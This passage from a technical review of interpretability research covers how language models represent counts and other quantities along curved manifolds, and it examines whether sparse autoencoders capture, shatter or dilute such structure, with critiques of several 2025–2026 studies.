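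For most character counts, two of the ten features are active. As the count rises, one fades while the next grows, so their weighted sum moves gradually from one feature's direction to the other's. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

The features and the curve therefore describe the same object. The count can be expressed either as which features are active and how strongly, or as a position along the curve. Crosscoders with smaller and larger dictionaries divided the curve into very similar ranges, which suggests that the division is not arbitrary. Some features did split further according to the line width. Sparse autoencoders do not always divide a curve so neatly ("What sparse autoencoders recover from curved structure").

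### Why the curve ripples

The model could have used one dimension for the count, or 150. With one dimension and equal steps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which removes most differences in length, so neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. With 150 perpendicular directions, every count would be easy to recognise, but the code would take up 150 of the stream's dimensions. A count of 42 would also be no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a small counting error would do as much harm as a large one.

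A better code makes neighbouring counts similar and distant counts unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the counts form a ring, so that there are no end points. As with the months, the best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves. Suppose that it keeps a constant and the waves with one and two cycles around the ring, which takes five dimensions, and gives them all equal weight. Two counts separated by an angle d then have a cosine similarity of

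(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

| Angle between two counts | Plain circle, two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.20 |

In the five-dimensional code, similarity drops faster between nearby counts than it does on the circle and stays closer to zero between distant ones. For vectors of the same length, the code's path is √2 times as long as the circle, which leaves more room between neighbours. But as counts get further apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing* and found it in the mean vectors, the probes and the feature directions.

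Ripples alone are weak evidence of what a model does with a count. In the researchers' simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their near neighbours and repel all the others, settling into a rippled curve without computing anything. The representations of month names ripple too, because of how often words occur together ("Months and weekdays arranged in circles"). The evidence that the model uses the character-count curve therefore comes from interventions and from the weights that read the curve.

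When the researchers removed the subspace that holds the curve from an early layer, the model's loss rose a lot where the next token was a line break and hardly at all elsewhere. For a baseline, they removed a random subspace of the same size. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the mean vector for the true count and added the mean vector for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they made the swap only within the six dimensions.

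### Building the curve, turning it and making the decision

Claude 3.5 Haiku first counts the characters in the current line, using attention heads in layer 0 that attend to the last line break by default. One of these heads attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output is then weighted towards counts of 5 to 20. Once the head attends only to ordinary tokens, the line must be about eight tokens long, and the output shifts towards a count of about 40. The head raises this estimate if the tokens it attends to are long and lowers it if they are short.

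Each of these heads writes along nearly a straight line. Other heads switch over at different distances from the line break, and together their outputs add up to the curve. The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The MLPs contribute only about a quarter as much as attention.

The model then compares the count with the line width. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier token's vector by another, and taking the dot product of the results. It copies more information from tokens with higher scores. Each line-break token's vector represents the width of the line it ends as a point on a second curve. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The matrices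 of what the paper calls a *boundary head* make each count's vector almost exactly parallel to the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. The matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

This step needs the extra dimensions because, if the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would just multiply them. A count of 45 would give a higher score for a width of 100 than for a width of 50, although the end of the line is much further away. On the idealised ring, moving every count forward by an angle s rotates the one-cycle pair of coordinates by s and the two-cycle pair by 2s. One matrix does this for all counts, whereas most curves with as many bends have no such matrix. The real curve is close to the ideal one, since fixed waves explain at most 10 per cent less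 of its variance than the same number of principal components.

The constant offset is better evidence for the shape than the swapped mean vectors. Those swaps, like the weekday swaps, would have worked even if the counts were scrambled within the subspace. But a single linear map probably couldn't pair every count with a slightly larger width unless the counts were in order.

A single boundary head gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses about three in a layer, each with a different offset. Their summed outputs trace a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes all the possible numbers of characters left.

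Finally, the model has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so their sum is like a point with two coordinates, and a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. If both quantities increased along the same direction, ten characters remaining and a three-letter word would add up to the same vector as three remaining and a ten-letter word, though only the first word fits. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which means that it correctly ranks a random token that comes before a line break and a random token that doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model does not always predict the next word correctly.

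Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word that consists of several tokens.

### A string that disrupts the count

An account of a mechanism should also predict how the mechanism fails. Gurnee and colleagues examined the counting heads in other kinds of text and found that some attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. A count might reasonably restart there. They then put "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. They compare this to a visual illusion.

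Any odd string might have had the same effect, so the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the break usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly mostly came from code or were separators, and sequences that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to do more damage. This is good support for the account because the researchers predicted it from the heads, not from the model's errors.

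### The complexity tax

One could also describe the same computation without the curve, as a long list of interactions between features for counts, widths and distances. Gurnee and colleagues think such a list may be true but is needlessly complicated if a simpler structure underlies it. They call this extra complexity a *complexity tax*. The curve reduces it here because one rotation replaces a table of interactions between count and width features.

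However, the team could draw the curve only because they knew what to measure. Averaging the activations for a count of 42 requires knowing which tokens have that count. The team had first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They also began with probes that assume a single direction, and did not expect the line width to appear only at line breaks.

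The dictionary features eventually pointed the researchers to the right quantities. Dozens of features seemed related to line breaks, but reading the texts that activated them did not show how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers ran the features on the synthetic text, where they controlled every width and count. This approach works for a number that a program can compute, but it is much harder to use for a concept such as irony, which nobody knows how to place on a scale in advance. Gurnee and colleagues ask for methods that find curves without such labels.

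### The same curve in other models

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta. They asked it for sentences with a set length and last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 track how much of the sentence is left, each most active at a different stage. The target lengths lie on one curve and the current positions on another, and the heads line up the two curves so that each position matches the corresponding length.

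The model uses these heads even when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will be the same length. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of two strings of 30 to 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24, the model usually ended the third string at about the shorter length. Two of the three authors had also worked on the Claude study and knew what to look for, but here they studied a different developer's model on a different task.

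A stricter test is to write down an exact formula for the curve and see how well it fits. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, using an ideal helix that places count v at

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

In three coordinates read from layer 5 with linear probes, the helix explained 69 per cent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150. For counts from 20 to 300, it explained only 18 per cent, because the activations did not make a second turn in these coordinates.

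The better figure is weak evidence for a helix. The ideal curve makes one turn every 155 characters, so it completes only 0.84 of a turn between 20 and 150, and many bent curves would fit about as well. The second turn was the real test of the shape, but the failure there is not conclusive. Todd and colleagues fitted the probes only to counts up to 150, and the curve may continue in directions that these probes do not detect.

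Ablations also suggest that the three helix coordinates miss the most important part of the code. Removing the top three principal components of the mean vectors increased the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing the three helix coordinates had little effect on widths up to 150, though it hurt performance more on longer lines. Both sets of directions show a helix-like pattern, but the model need not store the count in the directions that predict it best.

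### Training a model towards a helix

Todd and colleagues then asked whether a cleaner helix would make the model better at line breaks. They added a small number of trainable weights to the first six layers and trained them to move the average activation for each count towards its place on the ideal helix, with no reward for correct line breaks. They trained on widths up to 150 and tested on widths up to 300. The table compares the results with those for other training targets.

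| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in a random three-dimensional subspace | 10.6 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 |

Training towards the helix achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, even though the method never uses the output. Most of that gain does not depend on the helix, though. Training the model so that a fixed linear probe read out the right number did almost as well, and even training towards a helix in a random subspace achieved about a third of the improvement.

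Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes elsewhere in the activations. The training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4 to 62.5 per cent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5 to 49.8 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed either score.

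The shape mattered more in the same group's experiment on month arithmetic. Training the model towards ideal versions of the circles that Llama uses for addition, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, raised accuracy from 36 to 73 per cent, as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Training it so that fixed linear probes read out the right numbers raised accuracy to only 46 per cent. Copying the improved circles into the original model again had almost no effect.

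### Steering along a curve

If a model represents a quantity along a curve, adding a fixed vector to change that quantity may produce an activation that no ordinary input produces. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

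They then tried to move the mean of the model's prediction from 300 to 500. Straight-line steering, which added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, brought the mean to 500 but made the spread much too large. Moving the activation along the fitted curve also brought the mean to 500, but kept the spread close to 100.

A straight line doesn't have to fail like this. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and averaging two equally wide parabolas centred on 300 and 700 gives a parabola of the same width centred on 500. The steering took place in the last layer, where the scores depend almost linearly on the activation, so the halfway point would have given a peak near 500 if the scores had followed exact parabolas. Perhaps the scores flatten out far from the mean, so that their average no longer has a clear peak at 500.

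Sarfati and colleagues also distinguish where activations lie from how a probe reads them. They trained probes for different values of the mean, and a probe trained on two neighbouring values worked only near those values on the curve. Steering with a suitably changing mixture of probe directions kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Their results cover numerical lists and leave open whether beliefs expressed in ordinary language have similar curves.

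In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a curve with steering along a straight line for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between values that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single value.

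Both comparisons give the curve an advantage, because the researchers fitted it through the average activations for the values in between. A path that passes through the average for Wednesday should produce the answer "Wednesday" whether or not the curve between the days means anything. A fairer comparison would use straight segments joining the same averages. If they worked as well, the curve's advantage would come from passing through those averages rather than from its shape between them.

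Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the activation curve match distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities, with a correlation of 0.999 for ages. The correlation was only 0.36 for straight-line distances between activations. But the distance along any path grows with the number of steps, so even random points joined in order of age would give a high correlation if the steps were about equally long.

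Their reverse experiment is more informative. They started from the outputs and searched for activations that made the model's answers change in the natural order, and the paths they found followed the bends of the activation curve. But they worked mainly at layer 28 of 32, which is close to the output. Gupta and colleagues had found that the weekday answers change in steps at layer 2.

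## What sparse autoencoders recover from curved structure

Gurnee and colleagues could tell that ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku described one curve of character counts because they knew the true count for every token. Such labels usually don't exist, and an SAE returns tens of thousands of separate directions without indicating which ones describe the same curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) works out what it would mean for an SAE to recover a curved shape, then tests whether trained SAEs do so.

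### Activations as sums of shapes

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of activations that they call an *additive mixture of manifolds*. Each activation vector x is a sum of a few points, each from a different shape:

x = the sum of fᵢ(mᵢ) over the few manifolds i that are active for this input

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as March on the ring of months, and fᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If manifold i is a ray (a half-line from the origin), then fᵢ(mᵢ) is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case of this formula in which every manifold is a ray.

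An SAE reconstructs activations from straight directions, so to capture a shape it needs at least as many directions as the shape's embedding dimension, which is 2 for a circle.

The mixture is harder to refute than the linear hypothesis, since almost any cloud of points lies near some sufficiently complicated surface. It is a definite claim only if the shapes are simple and few are active at once. Bhalla and colleagues treat the mixture as a case they can analyse exactly and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

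### Two shared directions or many local ones

Suppose the point for angle θ on a circle is (cos θ, sin θ). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but an SAE's activations cannot be negative, so by themselves these directions reach only a quarter of the circle. With a constant offset of (−1, −1), the activations become 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative, and the two directions together with the offset rebuild every point exactly. Bhalla and colleagues use the term *capture* for cases like this, where a fixed group of at most k directions rebuilds the whole shape.

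The SAE could instead spread many directions around the circle and activate only the nearest one. This is called *shattering*. Each direction responds to one stretch of the circle, like a place cell. The table compares the two approaches for a circle of radius 1.

| Arrangement | Directions | Active at once | Average sum of activations | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, with offset | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0% |
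| Shattering | 8 | 1 | 0.97 | 5.0% |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.3% |
| Shattering | 24 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

Shattering uses more dictionary entries than capture, but it halves both the number active at once and the sum that the standard penalty applies to. In this example, capture's offset is always present, so both directions must be active at strength 1 to cancel it even when a text has nothing to do with the circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart need no offset, because any point on the circle is a positive mixture of two of them, but strict capture allows only two directions.

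*Dilution* lies between the two. Several directions are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the shape, so many directions redundantly encode the same part of the shape. All three arrangements can reconstruct the activations well, so a low reconstruction error cannot be used to tell which one an SAE has learned.

### When a dictionary can capture a shape

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. The shape must lie in a flat space of k dimensions, and the dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly that space. No two directions in the dictionary may have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value, where

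μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE's error on the shape is at most λ, an idealised decoder then captures the shape with an error of order λ.

The limit comes from earlier work on sparse recovery, and a short calculation shows why it has this form. Suppose a point is a weighted sum of k directions, and the largest coefficient is c in absolute value. The point's dot product with that coefficient's direction is at least c − (k − 1)μc in absolute value, because each of the other directions can cancel at most μc. Its dot product with any direction not in the sum is at most kμc in absolute value. A decoder that picks the direction with the largest absolute dot product therefore picks one in the sum if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. It can then subtract the part of the point it has explained and repeat the step.

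For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Any three directions in a plane include two whose dot product is at least 1/2 in absolute value, so the condition rules out a third direction in the circle's plane. When a circle is shattered into twelve tiles, for example, neighbouring tiles have a dot product of 0.87, well above the limit. The theorem therefore excludes the alternatives to capture by assumption. For a shape that needs six dimensions, as the character-count curve roughly does, the limit is 1/11, or about 0.09. That is about the largest overlap one would expect among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the smaller dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained on a language model.

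The idealised decoder can also search for the best directions one at a time for each input and give them negative strengths, whereas an SAE computes all its activations in one step and keeps only positive ones. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary would be enough for such a decoder, but not that training finds one.

### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers to see what training does find. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and helices, and placed these 48 shapes at random angles in 128 dimensions. Each test vector was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They then trained top-k SAEs with 512 dictionary entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

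The capture score measures how much of one shape's contribution can be rebuilt using only the activations of the few directions that explain the most variance in it. The score was highest with about four active entries. With fewer, the SAEs split shapes across unrelated groups of directions, and with many more, the shapes became diluted.

The best number of active entries, four, is lower than the geometry would suggest. The eight kinds of shape have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so fully capturing four shapes at once would take 10 or 11 active entries. With four, the SAE has only one per shape, so the peak may mark the best available compromise rather than full capture. When the researchers grouped directions by which ones were active together, the groups matched the true shapes most cleanly with 8 to 16 active entries, a range that includes the estimated 10 or 11 for full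 capture.

The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model. Its 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, counting one for each line segment, so they could have fitted into the 128 available without overlapping. They overlap only because the researchers placed them at random.

### Years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions. They produced nine shapes, including ones for colours, ages, years and weekdays, from prompts that vary one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". None of the designs achieved compact capture. The variance explained kept rising as more directions were allowed per shape and levelled off only well beyond the embedding dimension, which means the shapes were diluted.

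A diluted shape can still have meaningful parts. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, one feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature shape, and another, about extreme heat, is active at the other. Each label is accurate for its part of the range. However, this split doesn't require curvature. An SAE would divide a straight line through the origin in the same way, because it cannot use a negative activation for cold and so needs one direction for each end.

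With the years, by contrast, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade. A last-digit feature is active in 1903, 1913 and 1923, so it is not detecting one local stretch of a curve. Last digit and decade look more like two separate properties, which is closer to what the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs and found that the SAEs' individual directions matched poorly, but their activations on the points of one shape matched well. The researchers infer that the SAEs preserve the shapes but not the features. Some of this agreement is unavoidable because, as they note, an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry somewhere in its code.

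### Grouping features by when they are active

If a shape is spread over many directions, researchers have to work out which directions belong together. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping directions with high cosine similarity. This can fail because two directions that together capture a circle may be perpendicular, and when many directions each cover a small part of a circle, those on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

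Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of activity instead. They write sᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(the sum of Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ over all pairs + the sum of hᵢ sᵢ over all features)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j depend on each other after controlling for all the other features. Under capture, the features of a shape are active together and their couplings are positive. Under shattering, they exclude one another and their couplings are negative. Under dilution, the couplings have mixed signs.

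Negative couplings are easy to miss in raw counts because even unrelated features rarely coincide. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens will coincide on about 100 tokens in a million. Two tiles of the same circle that are just as active will coincide on none, which is far below the 100 expected by chance.

The researchers took the top three features for each of three shapes, representing colours, weekdays and temperatures, and checked which measures of similarity grouped the nine features by shape. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did so most clearly and about equally well. Cosine similarity failed to group them correctly. The test was small, and the nine features were hand-picked.

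Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias from one SAE's features. It also found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is, so it can be used to generate new hypotheses. Judging how reliable these hypotheses are would require comparing the share of all its groups that form a coherent shape with the same share for groups of unrelated features with similar activity. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because features with several roles blur the groups.

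### Different seeds, different features

SAEs that differ only in the random seed used to initialize them also learn different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that when they trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

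In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted an individual feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

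Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mostly mentioned surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

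The unstable features nevertheless lie in a similar region of activation space from one seed to the next. A classifier trained to recognise them by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, and the main axes of one SAE's unstable features also captured those of other SAEs well. This overlap is less striking than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests, because the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of that of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture 60 per cent of the variance of any evenly spread set of vectors. The classifier is better evidence, because a random region would not help it recognise unstable features.

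Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved shapes would cause such instability, because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. However, a simple circle could not produce the mismatches that Gerasimov and colleagues counted. If two SAEs each spread at least four directions evenly around the same circle, every direction in one is within 45 degrees of a direction in the other, so their cosine is at least 0.707, which passes the test. In three dimensions, the nearest direction can be further away. For example, the diagonal through a cube has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the cube's three axes. The explanation therefore requires shapes or subspaces with more dimensions than a ring of weekdays has.

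### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small SAE may have one feature for dogs where a larger one has a feature for each of several breeds. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. On a curve, splitting has no natural stopping point. Going from 12 tiles to 24 reduces the unexplained variance of the circle from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent, and 48 tiles would reduce it further.

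In *absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a network represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), so a text about a dog has the activation vector (1, 1). A faithful dictionary rebuilds this vector with two entries whose activations add up to 2. A dictionary whose dog entry points along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it just as well with that entry alone, at activation 1.41. Training favors the second dictionary because its total activation is lower. But its "animal" entry is active for cats and horses and inactive for dogs, so using it to detect animals would miss every dog. Shi and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the documented failures of SAEs. Absorption can occur without curved structure, since both features in this example are straight directions.

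Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that larger dictionaries converge on something real. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, that at most K features are active at once, and that every combination of K features can occur. They prove that a smaller dictionary can then describe every activation exactly only if it uses at least twice as many entries for some activations. For example, a vocabulary with the single word "sidewalktree" instead of "sidewalk" and "tree" is smaller, but it needs extra words to describe a tree in a field.

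A second theorem predicts that an SAE too small to hold every feature will learn the most common ones if its sparsity is set suitably. Features found by small SAEs should therefore persist in larger ones. General features that split into specific ones as the dictionary grows should eventually return alongside them.

Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger size. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. For principal components, the share was zero in most pairs and never above 15 per cent. The SAEs were also tested on three hierarchies, of word prefixes, geography and species, and one of the two largest sizes recovered each level best. However, some general features disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned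 at larger sizes.

These results are evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary. They come from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search, so they may not carry over to the residual stream. A feature could also appear in SAEs of many sizes without being a basic unit. Gupta and colleagues found that the days of the week form seven separate clusters in Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs of many sizes would learn the same seven directions from such clusters, even though the days are also arranged in a ring.

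### SAEs with nearly random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built random baselines by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. In one, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them. In another, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, apart from a threshold. In a third, the soft-frozen baseline, each decoder direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

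A fully trained SAE scored close to the best baseline on each of three tests, though no single baseline does well on all of them. The SAE scored 0.90 on how well short descriptions predict when its features are active, against 0.87 for the best baseline. It scored 0.72 against 0.69 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.72 against 0.73 on targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there. The table gives the averages for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

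| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection, one feature | Concept detection, five features | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across three layers and two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 of 30 on concept detection with one feature, and in 20 of 30 on edits.

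The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can have a component along a real feature about 30 times as large as a random direction typically would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which still permits a perpendicular component of 0.31, the edit score fell only to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64. The standard tests therefore don't require a direction to point mainly at the feature it supposedly represents, but they don't show that the learned part of the direction is useless.

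Large dictionaries also make concept detection easier. With 73,728 features, some will correlate with a given concept by chance, and the test uses the best ones, so a random encoder can score well above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

The tests are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. He ran each test five times on one SAE trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For concept detection with one feature, scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise, so a gap of 0.03 is within the noise. Two other tests were worse because, at some settings, their scores worsened as the SAEs trained. When Chanin compared four similar variants of one design, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured only how well the SAE rebuilds activations.

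Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, because a poor test could make a good SAE look bad. Each data point was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

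The compressed sensing formula k log(m/k) gives about 101 for these numbers, so, ignoring constants, 100 dimensions is close to the minimum an ideal decoder would need to read the features. The task was still possible, since the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions when every feature was equally common. The SAEs that did badly found almost only the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues treat this as a failure. Peng and colleagues predict the same result for a dictionary that is too small, but this dictionary had 3,200 entries, enough for every feature.

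### Dark matter

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly, and researchers call the error *dark matter*. If the error consisted only of feature directions that the dictionary had no room for, a linear map should predict much of it from the original activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses such a map to split the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it does not. Compared with new SAEs trained on the linear part, those trained on the nonlinear part had higher error and learned features that were harder to interpret.

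A larger or more specialised dictionary can reduce the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma-2-9b. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. They seem to have had room for directions that the general SAEs left out.

Curved structure is one possible source of the nonlinear part of the error. On the circle with twelve tiles, the error is zero at the centre of each tile, grows towards the edges and changes sign at the boundary. The best linear map predicts only 2.3 per cent of this error's variance, so nearly all of it would count as nonlinear dark matter. But even if every true feature is a direction, an encoder that activates the wrong entries also produces errors that no linear map predicts, so splitting the error into linear and nonlinear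 parts does not distinguish the two causes.

### Steering, detection and matching

People mostly want to use SAEs to find concepts in a model or to steer it. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for both tasks on two Gemma models. Prompts steered the models most reliably, followed closely by fine-tuning. Simple statistics of the activations detected concepts best. SAEs did worse on both tasks.

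Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels caused the SAEs' weak benchmark results. The benchmark had used labels that a language model wrote for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With features chosen this way, steering Gemma-2-9b with SAEs scored about the same as the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. Prompting still scored higher.

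Selecting features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference. Features chosen only because they respond to a topic, such as baseball, therefore also tend to make the model write about that topic. This is good evidence that those features reflect more than a pattern in the dataset.

The comparison with LoRA is less even. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas the benchmark did not select concepts to suit each method. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, while the benchmark used one strength for all. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on the benchmark's usual labels, so the tags were probably easier. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but the dictionary may have no good feature for the particular concept someone needs.

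*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) includes the kind of baseline that Korznikov and colleagues ask for. It uses SAE features to match formal mathematics written for different proof-checking systems, such as Lean and Metamath, and gives rare features more weight, as search engines do with rare words. This method beat every baseline when matching from Lean to two other systems, at each layer and dictionary size tested. A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, with the same weighting, did worse than the plain activations on every task. Without the weighting, the SAE features also did worse than the plain activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. The learned directions therefore contributed something that random ones did not, but only with the weighting.

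### A flawed method or the wrong target

These failures have two possible explanations. One is that SAEs are a poor way to find directions. Absorption and the results on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data support this, because in both cases the true features are directions and the SAE still misses them. Better training might help in these cases, since the top-k SAE succeeded on the easier version of the same data, but a better theory of curved structure would not.

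The other reading is that SAEs work roughly as designed, but single directions are the wrong thing to look for. Bhalla and colleagues take this view and use it to explain why steering with single features is often unreliable. Suppose an activation lies at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Adding the feature for the point a quarter of the way round, (0, 1), moves the activation off the circle instead of along it, to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as far from the centre.

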